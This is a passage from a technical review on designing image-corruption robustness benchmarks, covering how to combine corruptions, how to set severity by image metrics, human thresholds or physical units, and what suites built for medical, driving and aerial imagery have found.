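Twelve disturbances form 66 pairs, and with five severity levels per disturbance, the pairs alone would require 1,650 settings. The team can reduce this number by choosing combinations that share a cause. A winter night brings low light, long exposure and noise together. Fog often comes with a wet lens, and heavy snowfall may worsen compression artifacts because so much changes between frames.

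Multiplying separate frequencies can greatly underestimate how often such combinations occur. Suppose the crossing has fog in 5% of all hours and condensation on the glass in 4%. If the two were independent, they would coincide in 0.2% of hours. But if condensation forms in half of the foggy hours, they coincide in 2.5% of hours, more than twelve times as often.

The order of the operations matters because darkening or blurring an image also reduces any noise already added, which makes the test too easy. Darkening an image to a fifth of its brightness and then adding noise with a spread of 10 steps leaves the noise at full strength. If the noise is added first, the darkening shrinks it to 2 steps. Averaging each pixel over a square of 5 by 5 pixels also reduces independent noise to a fifth. In a real camera, the lens blurs the light before the sensor adds noise, so blurring an already noisy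 image makes it much cleaner than a real one.

The safest order for applying corruptions follows the imaging pipeline. At the crossing, fog comes first, then water on the lens, defocus and motion blur, sensor noise, the camera's processing, compression, and lost data. Ceccarelli and Secci record whether a failure affects the incoming light, the raw sensor data or the finished image, which makes it easier to place in this order.

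### Removing redundant items

A long list usually contains several causes with almost the same effect. Zendel, Honauer and colleagues grouped the hazards for *WildDash* into ten clusters, such as blur, overexposure and particles in the air, partly because people can't always tell whether motion or poor focus blurred an image. Hu and colleagues began with 50 image operations and judged 45 relevant to safety. They kept the 31 that can vary continuously, then chose at most one for each checklist entry, which left eight.

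Another way to measure the similarity between corruptions is to correlate the errors they cause in the same model. Kar and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.32 between pairs of standard corruptions and 0.28 between pairs of their own, so their set is only slightly less repetitive by this measure. Laugros and colleagues' overlapping score is an alternative.

Two corruptions that look alike may still deserve separate entries in the suite. Defocus and motion blur, for example, need different fixes: a technician can refocus the lens to correct defocus, but has to shorten the exposure to reduce motion blur. If the team merges two corruptions, it should add their frequencies so that the merged entry doesn't get too little weight.

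Uneven numbers of variants also distort an average. Dirt accounts for 36 of Ceccarelli and Secci's 130 configurations, and most detectors tolerated it well. A plain average over all configurations would give dirt a weight of 28%, compared with 7% if each of the 15 failures counted equally. Averaging within each failure first, and then across failures, weights them equally.

### Documenting the suite and holding part of it back

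The documentation should let another team regenerate every image and challenge every choice. For each corruption, it records the evidence that the disturbance occurs, the formula and software version, the parameter limits with their units, the random seeds, the place in the processing order and the rule for labels. It also lists the disturbances the team left out and why. If the operator replaces the lamps or the radio link, this record shows which parts of the suite are out of date.

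Records for individual images help trace failures. *WildDash* rates each of its ten hazard clusters as absent, low or high in every image, so users can compare a model's scores at different levels of a hazard. A synthetic suite can store a link from each corrupted image to its clean original, which lets users compare a model's results on matched pairs.

The detector's developers should not see the whole suite. *WildDash* publishes the labels of 70 images for development and withholds those of its 156 test images. The crossing's team could likewise withhold the recordings from certain days, along with their corrupted versions, because neighbouring frames from the same day are too similar to count as new.

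The team should also reserve some types of corruption for the final test. Developers ought to train the detector on known hazards such as fog, and the reserved days then show how well it handles fog in new scenes, but not how it handles a disturbance that nobody anticipated. To test that, the team could keep spider webs and flickering lamps out of the development set. Mintun and colleagues recommend that the reserved types differ clearly from those used in development. Once the developers have adjusted the detector to the results, these types are no longer unfamiliar, and the next version needs new ones.

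## Setting severity: image measurements and human experiments

Once a team has set limits on a corruption's parameters, it has to divide the range between them into severity levels. Level numbers only order the settings of one corruption, so level 3 of JPEG compression has no fixed relation to level 3 of fog, to level 3 in another benchmark, or to any condition at a real site. A team can give the levels meaning by measuring how much the image changes, testing what people still recognise in it, or using physical units such as metres of visibility.

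### Level numbers and difficulty

Saxena and colleagues found large mismatches between severity and difficulty. Across nine vision-language models, the mildest level of glass blur, which imitates frosted glass, lowered accuracy on MMBench by an average of 8.1 points, while the strongest level of darkening lowered it by only 1.6. Within one corruption, a higher severity level can also reduce accuracy less than a lower one. For the Qwen3-VL models, glass blur lowered accuracy by 7.0 points at the low level, 5.6 at the middle level and 4.1 at the high level.

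A higher severity level caused a smaller loss at least once in 30.2% of model-corruption pairs on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro. If the three levels had no relation to difficulty, this would happen in about 83% of pairs, because only one of the six possible orders rises throughout. The levels therefore carry some information about difficulty. The MMMU-Pro figure may be inflated, because about half the losses at the high level were no more than one point. Each of the 532 questions is worth 0.19 points, so a few questions could reverse the order of two levels.

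Corruptions that look alike can also start to affect a model at different severity levels. In *SwordBench*, the accuracy of the image-text model CLIP starts to drop visibly at level 3 of Gaussian noise but only at level 4 of shot noise. The rate of decline also varies between corruptions. In *CrowdCC* (2026), a crowd-counting benchmark, relative degradation rises tenfold from the lightest to the strongest level of one defocus effect and far less for several other corruptions.

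### Sorting corruptions by cause and effect

Becker and colleagues describe each corruption by its cause and its visible effect, and measure its strength separately. The cause is one of four stages of the imaging pipeline, from environment to transfer. The effect is one of eleven: noise, blur, weather, compression, colour, illumination, geometry, resolution, occlusion, texture and contrast, or changes over time. They use twelve combinations of cause and effect as standard groups. For example, Gaussian noise belongs to "sensor, noise" and JPEG compression to "processing, compression".

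A team can use the grid to find gaps in its suite. None of the 19 ImageNet-C-style functions that Becker and colleagues classified belongs to the transfer stage, so a suite copied from ImageNet-C would not test the level crossing's camera for data lost on the radio link.

The groups are too coarse to choose only one corruption from each, since defocus and motion blur are both in the group "sensor, blur". Some corruptions have several causes or effects. Becker and colleagues assign these to groups by the dominant cause or effect, and deciding which one is dominant is a matter of judgement.

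### Measuring the change in the image

Becker and colleagues measure corruption strength by comparing each corrupted image with its clean original on three standard metrics and averaging each metric over many images.

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) depends on the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between corresponding pixel values:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE).

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is measured in decibels (dB), and a lower value means a stronger corruption. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, a root-mean-square error of 25.5 gives 20 dB, and an error of 2.55 gives 40 dB.

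The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows x and y at the same place in the two images:

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)].

Here μ is the average brightness in a window, σ² the variance of the brightness, σₓᵧ the covariance of the two windows, and C₁ and C₂ small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1. Becker and colleagues report 1 − SSIM, so higher values mean stronger corruption.

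Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) is a weighted distance between the internal features that a trained neural network computes for the two images. It is 0 for identical images and higher for images that are less alike.

The table shows some of their results for ImageNet-C-style corruptions of photographs from COCO, a standard object detection dataset.

| Corruption | Measure | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
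|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | PSNR | 22.3 dB | 19.0 dB | 15.8 dB | 13.1 dB | 10.6 dB |
| Fog | PSNR | 13.9 dB | 12.9 dB | 12.3 dB | 12.2 dB | 11.8 dB |
| Fog | LPIPS | 0.206 | 0.255 | 0.311 | 0.340 | 0.404 |
| JPEG compression | PSNR | 28.1 dB | 27.2 dB | 26.7 dB | 25.5 dB | 24.4 dB |
| JPEG compression | LPIPS | 0.215 | 0.258 | 0.286 | 0.354 | 0.416 |
| Elastic transform | PSNR | 14.4 dB | 12.8 dB | 18.7 dB | 18.6 dB | 18.2 dB |
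| Elastic transform | LPIPS | 0.424 | 0.511 | 0.207 | 0.332 | 0.404 |

Elastic transform is milder at level 3 than at level 2. Its PSNR rises from 12.8 to 18.7 dB, so the typical pixel error falls from about 59 to 30 brightness steps. SSIM and LPIPS show the same reversal. A model may therefore do better at level 3 than at level 2 only because the distortion is weaker.

Image measures sometimes rank corruptions differently. Even the weakest fog changes an image much more than the strongest JPEG compression when measured by PSNR, but only half as much when measured by LPIPS. Fog alters the brightness of almost every pixel but leaves most shapes intact, whereas heavy compression alters fine detail. A team that adjusts two corruptions to equal strength will therefore get different severity levels depending on the measure.

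Such measurements can also reveal programming faults. Becker and colleagues measured 24 distortions from research on image quality, and five of them, including quantization and colour shift, produced no measurable change at any level. Testing a model on these five amounts to testing it on clean images. Another function, a linear contrast change, gave 0.9 dB at levels 1, 2 and 4, which means the image was almost completely destroyed, but more than 31 dB at levels 3 and 5.

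The SSIM values need checking. At level 5, Gaussian blur has similar PSNR and LPIPS values in the ImageNet-C and image-quality versions, but 1 − SSIM is 0.032 in one and 0.393 in the other. Different software settings are a likely reason, so a team should document the settings it uses.

Becker and colleagues used these functions to build COCO-Degradation, a benchmark that applies 59 corruptions at five levels to 5,000 photographs. They tested the detector YOLOv10-m and repeated the tests with three others. The ImageNet-C-style functions generally hurt detection more than the image-quality distortions at the same level. Becker and colleagues attribute this to the ImageNet-C-style functions being meant to stress models, while the image-quality distortions are meant to span differences in visible quality. The functions that changed nothing probably also contributed to the gap.

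The benchmark's 16 simulated camera and system failures caused more abrupt losses. Some of these failures have no natural scale. For example, images with the simulated broken sensor fault measured about 19.1 dB at all five severity levels. A test report would better describe such a fault as present or absent.

### Why image distance does not measure difficulty

Becker and colleagues call their measurements descriptive, not predictive. PSNR, for example, weights every pixel equally, but detection may depend on one pixel in two thousand. Suppose that, at the crossing, a patch of dirt hides a distant person who covers 1,000 pixels of a 1,920 by 1,080 frame, and that the patch differs from the person by 51 brightness steps. The PSNR is 47 dB, which is almost perfect, although the person has disappeared. Brightening the whole frame by 25 steps gives a PSNR of only 20 dB but may not affect detection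 at all.

Experiments on removing fog from images confirm the problem. In *FogDrive*, Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026) generated driving scenes in a simulator, added fog, and tried to restore the images with different programs before running a vehicle detector. The table gives the detection scores for light fog as mean average precision, which is the average precision averaged over the vehicle classes.

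| Input to the detector | PSNR | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Foggy image, untreated | 14.0 dB | 0.561 |
| Restored by a 2009 method without training | 13.0 dB | 0.627 |
| Restored by a neural network adapted to these scenes | 26.4 dB | 0.609 |

The older method moved the images further from the clean originals but helped the detector most. Panwar and colleagues suggest that the method boosts contrast, making vehicle outlines clearer, while PSNR is higher when colour and texture are faithful to the original.

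Image measurements are still useful for ordering the levels of one corruption. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) set the levels of six new camera and transmission faults before testing any model. Level 1 had to be near 25 dB and level 5 near 12 to 14 dB on 500 images per dataset, with steady degradation in between. But the new faults were often harsher at level 5 than the ImageNet-C corruptions, and the paper warns against treating equal levels of different corruptions as equally difficult.

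*AegisBench* (2026), a test of finding people in aerial photographs, assigns each corruption its own image statistic, such as a measure of contrast. Averaged over 20 images, this statistic must consistently rise or consistently fall from one severity level to the next. A single image can still break the order because the corruptions are partly random. Eight of the nine corruptions passed this check directly. The paper does not claim that any level corresponds to conditions in an actual incident.

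Full-reference measures such as PSNR compare an image with its clean original, so they cannot measure the severity of fog in an ordinary recording, which has no matching clear image.

### Testing what people tolerate

Hu and colleagues set severity by human performance. They argue that a change in an image that does not affect people's decisions should not affect the model's either. To find such changes, they needed a measure of strength that works across corruptions and images, because the same setting can have opposite effects on different images. For example, brightening helps people with a dark photograph but not with a bright one.

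They defined visual change as

Δ = 1 − VIF,

where visual information fidelity (VIF) estimates how much of the original's visual information remains. Δ runs from 0 for no loss to 1 for complete loss. They also set it to 0 if VIF indicates an improvement or if a second measure indicates that people cannot see the change. VIF suits noise, blur and changes in brightness or colour, but not distortions that move objects.

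Hu and colleagues tested eight transformations, with 1,000 pairs of original and altered images for each. About 2,000 people recruited online looked at pictures for 200 milliseconds each and decided whether they showed a car. A noise pattern followed each picture to limit further processing in the brain. Nobody saw two versions of the same picture. Five people judged each image, which gave 40,000 answers on altered images and 40,000 on originals.

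For each transformation, Hu and colleagues sorted the images by Δ and looked for the correctness threshold, the point at which people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals. The prediction threshold is the point at which people's answers began to agree significantly less with those given for the originals. The researchers repeated the experiment for four transformations on CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small pictures.

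| Transformation | Correctness, ImageNet | Prediction, ImageNet | Correctness, CIFAR-10 | Prediction, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | | |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | | |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Shift of red, green and blue values | 0.82 | 0.67 | | |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
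| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | | |

The thresholds depend on the number of answers collected as well as on human vision. If people are right on 95% of originals, a drop of about 3.6 percentage points can be detected with 100 answers at one strength, and a drop of about 1.1 points with 1,000. A larger experiment would therefore tend to find lower thresholds. A better definition of the threshold would be the estimated strength at which human accuracy falls by a fixed amount that matters, such as 2 points.

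### Turning human tolerance into a requirement

Hu and colleagues derive two requirements from the thresholds. Correctness-preservation requires the model to be at least as accurate on images altered up to the correctness threshold as on the originals. Prediction-preservation requires the model's answers on original images and on images altered up to the prediction threshold to agree at least as often as they do when the changes are barely visible. This second check needs no labels, but a consistently wrong model can pass it, as is also true of the label-flip probability in DeepBench.

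To check correctness, let m₀ be the accuracy on originals and m₁ the accuracy on altered images within the tolerated range. The model meets the requirement with 95% confidence if

(m₀ − m₁) + 1.645 · σ ≤ 0,

where σ is the standard deviation of the estimated difference. For the network ResNet-50 under Gaussian noise, the difference was 0.0045 and σ was 0.0061, so

0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 = 0.0145.

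This is above zero, so the test does not show that ResNet-50 meets the requirement. Subtracting the same margin gives −0.0055, so the test does not show a violation either. With this σ, a model could pass only if it were at least 1 percentage point more accurate on noisy images than on clean ones. A requirement that allows a loss of up to 2 points would be easier to interpret, and ResNet-50 would have met it.

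ResNet-50's error rate also nearly doubled, from 0.47% on the originals to 0.92% on the noisy images, although the absolute difference was small. Whether this matters depends on the consequences of an error, which the requirement does not cover. A model with poor clean accuracy could pass, as long as the corruption did not make it worse.

None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. The strictness of the test may explain some of these results, especially for the ImageNet models, most of which lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy. The losses on CIFAR-10 were larger and showed a gap in the standard benchmark, which leaves out stronger JPEG compression at which people can still recognize the images. RLAT had the best accuracy of seven models on the benchmark's JPEG images, at 99.1%, but it fell to 94.4% and ranked fifth over the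 full range of compression that people tolerate.

A second reported gap is doubtful. Under JPEG compression, RLATAugMixNoJSD, a related model, ranked second for accuracy but last for consistent predictions, while RLAT ranked first for consistency. Yet RLAT lost 4.8 points of accuracy, so at least 4.8% of its predictions must have changed. Its consistency can therefore be at most 95.2%, but the published figure is 97.7%. Swapping the two models' consistency figures would remove most of the conflict, so the table may contain a mix-up.

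### Covering the whole range

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, extended the experiment to 14 corruptions, 16 kinds of object and 7,718 participants. Instead of a single threshold, they estimated a curve s(v) that gives accuracy at each visual change v. Their robustness score is the area under it:

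R = ∫₀¹ s(v) dv.

The ImageNet-C images covered only 33% to 59% of the range of visual change, depending on the corruption. For Gaussian noise, almost none of the images had a visual change below 0.5. As a result, two networks with nearly equal accuracy on ImageNet-C's noisy images had different scores over the whole range.

The area under the curve weights every degree of visual change equally, although mild noise may be far more common than severe noise at a real site. Shen and colleagues note that other weights are possible.

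As noise increased, people's accuracy fell along similar curves for all four types of noise. The five types of blur also had similar curves to one another. A team can therefore save money by running the human experiment on one type from each group and reusing the result for the others. It still has to test the model on every type, because most networks performed better under heavy uniform noise than under heavy Gaussian noise.

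### Is human vision the right standard?

A human threshold is good evidence that the correct answer can still be determined from images within it, but people's failure beyond it does not show that the answer is lost. Under Gaussian noise with a visual change above 0.85, the three best of the 21 networks that Shen and colleagues tested were more accurate than people, so many of those images evidently still contained enough information to determine the answer.

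Some applications need a model to work on images that people cannot interpret. A detector at the crossing still has to detect someone on the tracks on a night so dark that a signaller would see only noise on the screen. Hu and colleagues' requirements stop at the human threshold, so they do not cover such images. If the deployment domain includes them, the suite should include them too, labelled from the clean originals. If no detector can find the person, the operator needs another sensor or a fallback.

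A model can also fail at different points from people. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses an experiment in which researchers cropped photographs until most people no longer recognised the object. Near this limit, a slight reduction in the image lowered recognition by 71 percentage points for people but only 14 for computer programs. When researchers chose crops at a neural network's limit, the network's recognition fell more than people's. Severity levels concentrated around a human threshold could therefore leave out the level at which the model's accuracy drops sharply.

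The 200-millisecond viewing time probably understates how well people can do. Hu and colleagues chose it to make the comparison with networks fair, but a signaller or a radiologist can look for longer. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested 24 people on rotated objects. With no time limit, people took about two seconds and their accuracy was 98.9%. With 40 or 150 milliseconds, their accuracy fell close to that of most of the networks. *What takes the brain so long* (2020) reports that people can recognise whole objects after seeing them for 50 milliseconds but need much longer for barely recognisable image fragments.

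Neither experiment used fog, noise or blur. Viewing time has little effect on accuracy for ordinary pictures. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) reports that accuracy after 100 milliseconds was within 92% of accuracy after two seconds. But tolerance thresholds depend on the hardest images, for which extra time is likely to help most. If so, brief viewing would set the thresholds too low, and models would not be required to handle some images that an attentive person could identify.

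The thresholds also depend on the images. People tolerated JPEG compression up to a visual change of 0.94 on ImageNet photographs but only 0.60 on the tiny images of CIFAR-10. Hu and colleagues say their thresholds can be reused only for images with the same characteristics, such as resolution and kind of object. They checked reuse within ImageNet by comparing the full set with two random subsets, each containing 60% of the images. The results agreed, but the test is weak because the subsets were drawn from the full set and shared many images with each other. At the crossing, even one camera may need several thresholds, because a person at 50 metres covers far fewer pixels than one at 10 metres.

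Tolerance also varies with what people are looking for, so a single tolerance for blurred mammograms would hide differences between types of abnormality. In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) blurred 720 breast X-ray examinations at nine levels, from none to severe, and gave them to ten radiologists. Each radiologist saw each examination once, at a random level. Blurring made tiny calcium deposits harder to diagnose for both radiologists and neural networks. It had no measurable effect on the radiologists' diagnosis of soft tissue lesions, but it did impair the networks' diagnosis.

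For an application, the most informative participants are the people who now do the task, viewing images from the site for as long as they usually have. The crossing's team could show signallers short clips from its own camera and ask whether anyone is on the tracks.

### Physical units

Makino and colleagues expressed the strength of their blur in millimetres on the breast, so a radiologist can compare it with the size of a lesion. Fog can similarly be measured by visibility in metres. Panwar and colleagues did this for FogDrive's 666 simulated scenes, each of which has a clear version and foggy versions with visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 metres.

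These figures make datasets comparable. Panwar and colleagues list levels of 600, 300 and 150 metres for Foggy Cityscapes, an earlier dataset of foggy street scenes. Its densest fog is therefore close to FogDrive's lightest, which readers could not tell from the labels "light" and "dense" alone.

The next table shows how a vehicle detector performed on FogDrive. Panwar and colleagues trained it once on clear images and once on each density of fog.

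| Visibility | Trained on clear images | Trained on the same fog |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.692 | |
| 165 m | 0.561 | 0.693 |
| 100 m | 0.459 | 0.716 |
| 50 m | 0.272 | 0.647 |

The score of the detector trained on clear images fell steadily as visibility decreased. The detectors trained on fog did slightly better at a visibility of 100 metres than at 165, so even a scale in metres does not measure difficulty for every model. Panwar and colleagues suggest that moderate fog hides distracting background while the labelled vehicles, which are at most 100 metres away, remain visible. At a visibility of 50 metres, the fog also hides the more distant vehicles.

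The effect of fog thus depends on visibility relative to distance. By the standard fog formula, an object at distance d keeps the share

t = 0.05^(d/V)

of its contrast at visibility V. For the crossing, the team can choose levels by the contrast left at the far end, 50 metres from the camera. The last column uses the coat from the earlier example, which differs from its background by 51 brightness steps in clear air.

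| Level | Visibility | Contrast left at 50 m | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 671 m | 80% | 41 steps |
| 2 | 293 m | 60% | 31 steps |
| 3 | 163 m | 40% | 20 steps |
| 4 | 93 m | 20% | 10 steps |
| 5 | 50 m | 5% | 3 steps |

Level 3 now corresponds to a condition that the operator can look up in weather records, which also show how often it occurs.

The team can measure visibility with the camera itself by putting up a black and white board at a known distance. If the difference between black and white on a board 40 metres away falls from 120 steps on a clear day to 36 in fog, t is 0.3 and the visibility is about 100 metres. Automatic exposure and contrast correction would distort this result, so the team should use raw sensor readings where it can. It can then compare real and synthetic images at the same visibility.

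Other corruptions need different units. Motion blur is measured by its length in pixels, which follows from speed and exposure time, compression by its bit rate, and dirt by the percentage of the glass it covers. One number may not be enough, because a single patch of mud can hide a person while the same area of scattered specks does not. Severities in different units also can't be compared directly. Finding how many pixels of blur equal a visibility of 100 metres, for example, requires measuring how each affects a particular task.

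The reliability of a physical unit also depends on the simulation behind it. Half of FogDrive's scenes take place at night, and the standard fog formula leaves out the glow around lamps and headlights. In those images, "100 metres" describes the density of the simulated fog, but a real camera at that visibility would record a different picture. Panwar and colleagues advise checking results from FogDrive against real measurements before applying them to real fog.

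## What suites built for medicine, driving, aerial images and crowds found

Building a corruption suite for one application takes far longer than downloading ImageNet-C, so the suite should reveal a weakness that generic corruptions miss or lead a team to choose a different model. To show that it does, researchers must run the same models on the same images with both kinds of corruption, because changing the dataset also changes how models rank. Most published suites allow only part of this comparison.

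### Medical images: two ideas of realism

Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024) built MedMNIST-C, a corruption suite of 224-by-224-pixel images for 12 medical datasets covering nine types of imaging. They searched the literature for the artefacts typical of each type of imaging. All 12 datasets get JPEG compression and pixelation, and the other corruptions depend on the imaging equipment.

| Images | Examples of specific corruptions | Source |
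|---|---|---|
| Tissue and blood under a microscope | Stain deposits, air bubbles | Preparation of the slide |
| Skin lesions | Black corners, printed characters | Edge of the dermatoscope, camera overlay |
| Chest X-rays and abdominal CT | Gamma correction | Adjustment of brightness after the scan |
| Breast ultrasound | Speckle noise | Scattering of the sound waves |

Some of the datasets contain many more examples of one class than of another, so Di Salvo and colleagues use the balanced error, which is 1 minus the average accuracy per class. If 95% of patients are healthy, a model that labels everyone healthy has an ordinary error of 5% but a balanced error of 50%. They then divide the balanced error by AlexNet's error, as in mCE.

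| Network | Balanced accuracy, clean | Balanced accuracy, corrupted | Error relative to AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 80.5% | 65.9% | 93.0 |
| DenseNet121 | 79.8% | 59.4% | 114.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.9% | 72.0% | 76.3 |
| AlexNet | 78.7% | 62.9% | 100.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.4% | 56.2% | 131.5 |

ResNet-50 does much better than AlexNet on ImageNet-C, with an mCE of 76.7, but does worse on the corrupted medical images. It is also behind AlexNet on the clean medical images, so tailoring the corruptions to medicine may not explain the reversal. Di Salvo and colleagues suspect the cause is the size of the training sets, some of which have about a thousand images or fewer.

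They also report that the task-specific artefacts had the least impact on ResNet-50, DenseNet121 and ViT-B/16. The scores do not show this, because each is relative to AlexNet's errors. ResNet-50 scored 95 for task-specific artefacts, so it made nearly as many errors as AlexNet, which could still be many. ViT-B/16's relative error was lower for noise (50) than for task-specific artefacts (71).

A second experiment used the corruptions as training augmentations for a small network, ResNet-18. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is 50 for guessing and 100 for perfect separation of the classes. Without augmentation, the network averaged 84.1 on the corrupted test images. Training with the tailored corruptions raised that average by 9.2 points, while RandAugment, a generic method that applies random image operations, raised it by 3.9.

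However, the network had trained on the corruptions in the test. When Di Salvo and colleagues tested it only on categories of corruption absent from its training, the gain shrank to 4.0 points. In that test, RandAugment did better on six datasets, worse on five and the same on one. Knowing the likely artefacts helps a developer prepare for them but gives little extra protection against others.

Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025), in *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, criticise MedMNIST-C for its low resolution and its reliance on corruptions specific to each type of imaging. Their suite, MediMeta-C, applies the same seven corruptions (Gaussian noise, impulse noise, motion blur, zoom blur, and changes in brightness, contrast and pixelation) to five higher-resolution datasets. Imam and colleagues therefore think a realistic medical suite needs detailed images and varied corruptions,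 whereas Di Salvo and colleagues think it needs corruptions matched to each type of imaging.

Neither group compared its simulated artefacts with real ones. Imam and colleagues argue that MediMeta-C is realistic because its images have the frequency pattern typical of medical pictures, and because a neural network's features differ clearly between clean and corrupted images. The difference in features shows only that the corruptions change the images, since a black bar across every scan would also change the features. Higher resolution may matter little for the models they tested, because CLIP-type models of this design normally shrink each picture to 224 by 224 pixels.

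The breast imaging results seem to show that changing the suite reverses the ranking of three medical models. The table gives each model's error as a percentage of the error of CLIP, a general-purpose model.

| Model | Mammograms, clean | Mammograms, corrupted | Ultrasound, clean | Ultrasound, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | 78.1 | 74.1 | 128.3 | 102.7 |
| BioMedCLIP | 90.1 | 88.9 | 79.2 | 67.6 |
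| UniMedCLIP | 102.6 | 104.7 | 79.2 | 64.7 |

The mammograms come from MediMeta-C and the ultrasound images from MedMNIST-C. MedCLIP ranks first on the mammograms and last on the ultrasound images, but it does the same on clean images, so the type of scan explains most of the reversal. The table does not compare tailored with generic corruptions, because Imam and colleagues scored both datasets on the same seven generic ones. These leave out speckle noise, the typical artefact of ultrasound.

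Some of the models were also too inaccurate for a robustness test, because corruption could lower their accuracy only slightly. On MediMeta-C's blood cells, CLIP classified 17.8% of the clean images correctly and 18.4% of the corrupted ones.

Imam and colleagues fine-tuned one of the medical models on a tenth of the clean training images from each dataset. Its mCE on the blood cells was 70.1, by far the best, and they credit it with resisting corruption. But the published ratios imply that its accuracy fell from about 80% on clean images to about 43% on corrupted ones, a far larger drop than for the models that hadn't learned the task. It was still the best choice for corrupted images because it had learned the task.

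*Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* (Ouaari, Vorwalder and Pfeifer, 2026) used MediMeta-C to test how 16 vision-language models rate image quality, rather than how they diagnose. The models rated each image from 1 to 5. A hospital could use such ratings to decide which scans to repeat. Pixelation lowered the average rating by 20.58%, while changes in brightness lowered it by 0.81%.

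Some models failed in the opposite direction. InternVL-14B rated one set of mammograms 31.4% higher with impulse noise added. Ouaari and colleagues suggest that it treated the specks as clinical features, since small calcium deposits can look similar. A generic corruption can thus resemble a meaningful feature in one type of image, and averaging results over all types would hide this effect.

The ratings also depended on irrelevant text. Telling the models that a clean image came from a world-class institution raised the average rating by 17.15%, almost as much as pixelation lowered it. These models would be a poor way to check severity levels or screen out unreadable scans. Ouaari and colleagues did not test whether lower ratings go with more diagnostic errors, so brightness may still cause such errors even though it had only a small effect on the ratings.

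### Driving: several sensors at once

The first driving suites followed the ImageNet-C template. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis and colleagues, 2019) applied ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions to street scenes and ordinary photographs, and found that standard detectors could fall to 30–60% of their original performance. *RoboDepth* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used 18 corruptions to test 42 models that estimate distance from images. Both suites degrade only camera images, although many automated cars also carry lidar, which measures distances with laser beams.

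Hao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MSC-Bench*, tested models that combine the two sensors. Six of the models detect objects in three dimensions, and four draw a map of lanes, crossings and road edges. The suite has 16 corruptions at three levels:

- **One sensor fails.** Two, four or five of the six cameras stop working, for example, or the lidar loses 8, 16 or 20 beams.
- **One cause affects both sensors.** Fog with a visibility of 300, 150 or 50 metres degrades the pictures and the laser measurements consistently. This group also includes snow, motion blur and misaligned sensors.
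- **Both sensors fail separately.** Six combinations pair a camera fault with a lidar fault.

Object detection performance dropped little when cameras were lost or when laser echoes were incomplete, but it dropped substantially when both faults occurred together. Losing lidar beams was among the most harmful corruptions even on its own. The detectors probably rely so heavily on lidar that they need the cameras mainly when the lidar data are poor. A suite that degraded only the camera images would have made these detectors look more robust than they are.

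How much this matters depends on how often the faults coincide. A failure in a shared power supply or a splash of mud could cause both at once. Hao and colleagues do not estimate how often this happens, and they report no comparison with real faults or weather.

They measure robustness with a resilience score, which is average accuracy under corruption divided by clean accuracy. The map models rank differently by this score than by their accuracy under corruption. The last column is the product of the first two.

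| Map model | Clean accuracy (mAP) | Resilience score | Average accuracy under corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| MapTR | 62.5 | 55.91% | 34.9 |
| GeMap | 66.5 | 55.25% | 36.7 |
| MBFusion | 66.1 | 50.83% | 33.6 |
| HIMap | 74.3 | 50.29% | 37.4 |

HIMap is the least resilient but still draws the most accurate maps on average, because its clean score is so much higher. Among the object detectors, Is-Fusion has the best clean score (74.0 against 72.9 for CMT). Under corruption, CMT scores about 49 and Is-Fusion about 46, so the corruption test would change which detector is chosen.

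*GRAPE-Bench*, the video suite whose synthetic and real rankings disagreed for some models, is one of the few suites with its own real test set. That set has 572 clips, including 190 in rain, 153 at night, 109 in snow and 100 in fog. The synthetic part applies rain, snow, fog and darkness to videos of accidents, and eight other corruptions to scenes of daily life. Each corruption has only one strength. The synthetic snow appears in the air but not on the ground, so it cannot test how a model performs when snow covers lane markings.

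Every video comes with three multiple-choice questions. A basic one might ask whether the car stopped for a red light, and a hard one might ask how many vehicles were waiting on the left. The language model Claude Opus 5.5 rated the safety relevance of the questions about the real clips from 0 to 100. The average was 73.0 for the basic questions and 51.5 for the hard ones. The table shows how many points of accuracy 23 models lost on average under synthetic corruption.

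| Corruption | Basic questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 12.2 | 7.0 |
| Snow | 13.9 | 6.7 |
| Fog | 11.4 | 7.2 |
| Darkness | 7.5 | 5.7 |
| Dirty or obscured glass | 27.1 | 14.0 |

An average over all questions therefore understates how much accuracy models lose on the basic questions, which are likely to matter most for safety. Models may lose more on these partly because they answer more of them correctly to begin with. The choice of questions can also change which model scores best. On the real clips, Kimi K3 was more accurate than Qwen3.8-Flash-Next over all questions (85.4% against 83.2%) but less accurate on the basic ones (86.7% against 89.5%).

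### Aerial images: small objects and clouds

*On the Robustness of Object Detection Models in Aerial Images* (He et al., 2023) applied 19 common corruptions to DOTA, a large set of labelled aerial images. It also added a separate test with clouds, which often block the view from above but rarely block a street-level camera's view. *AegisBench* (2026) narrows the task to detecting people.

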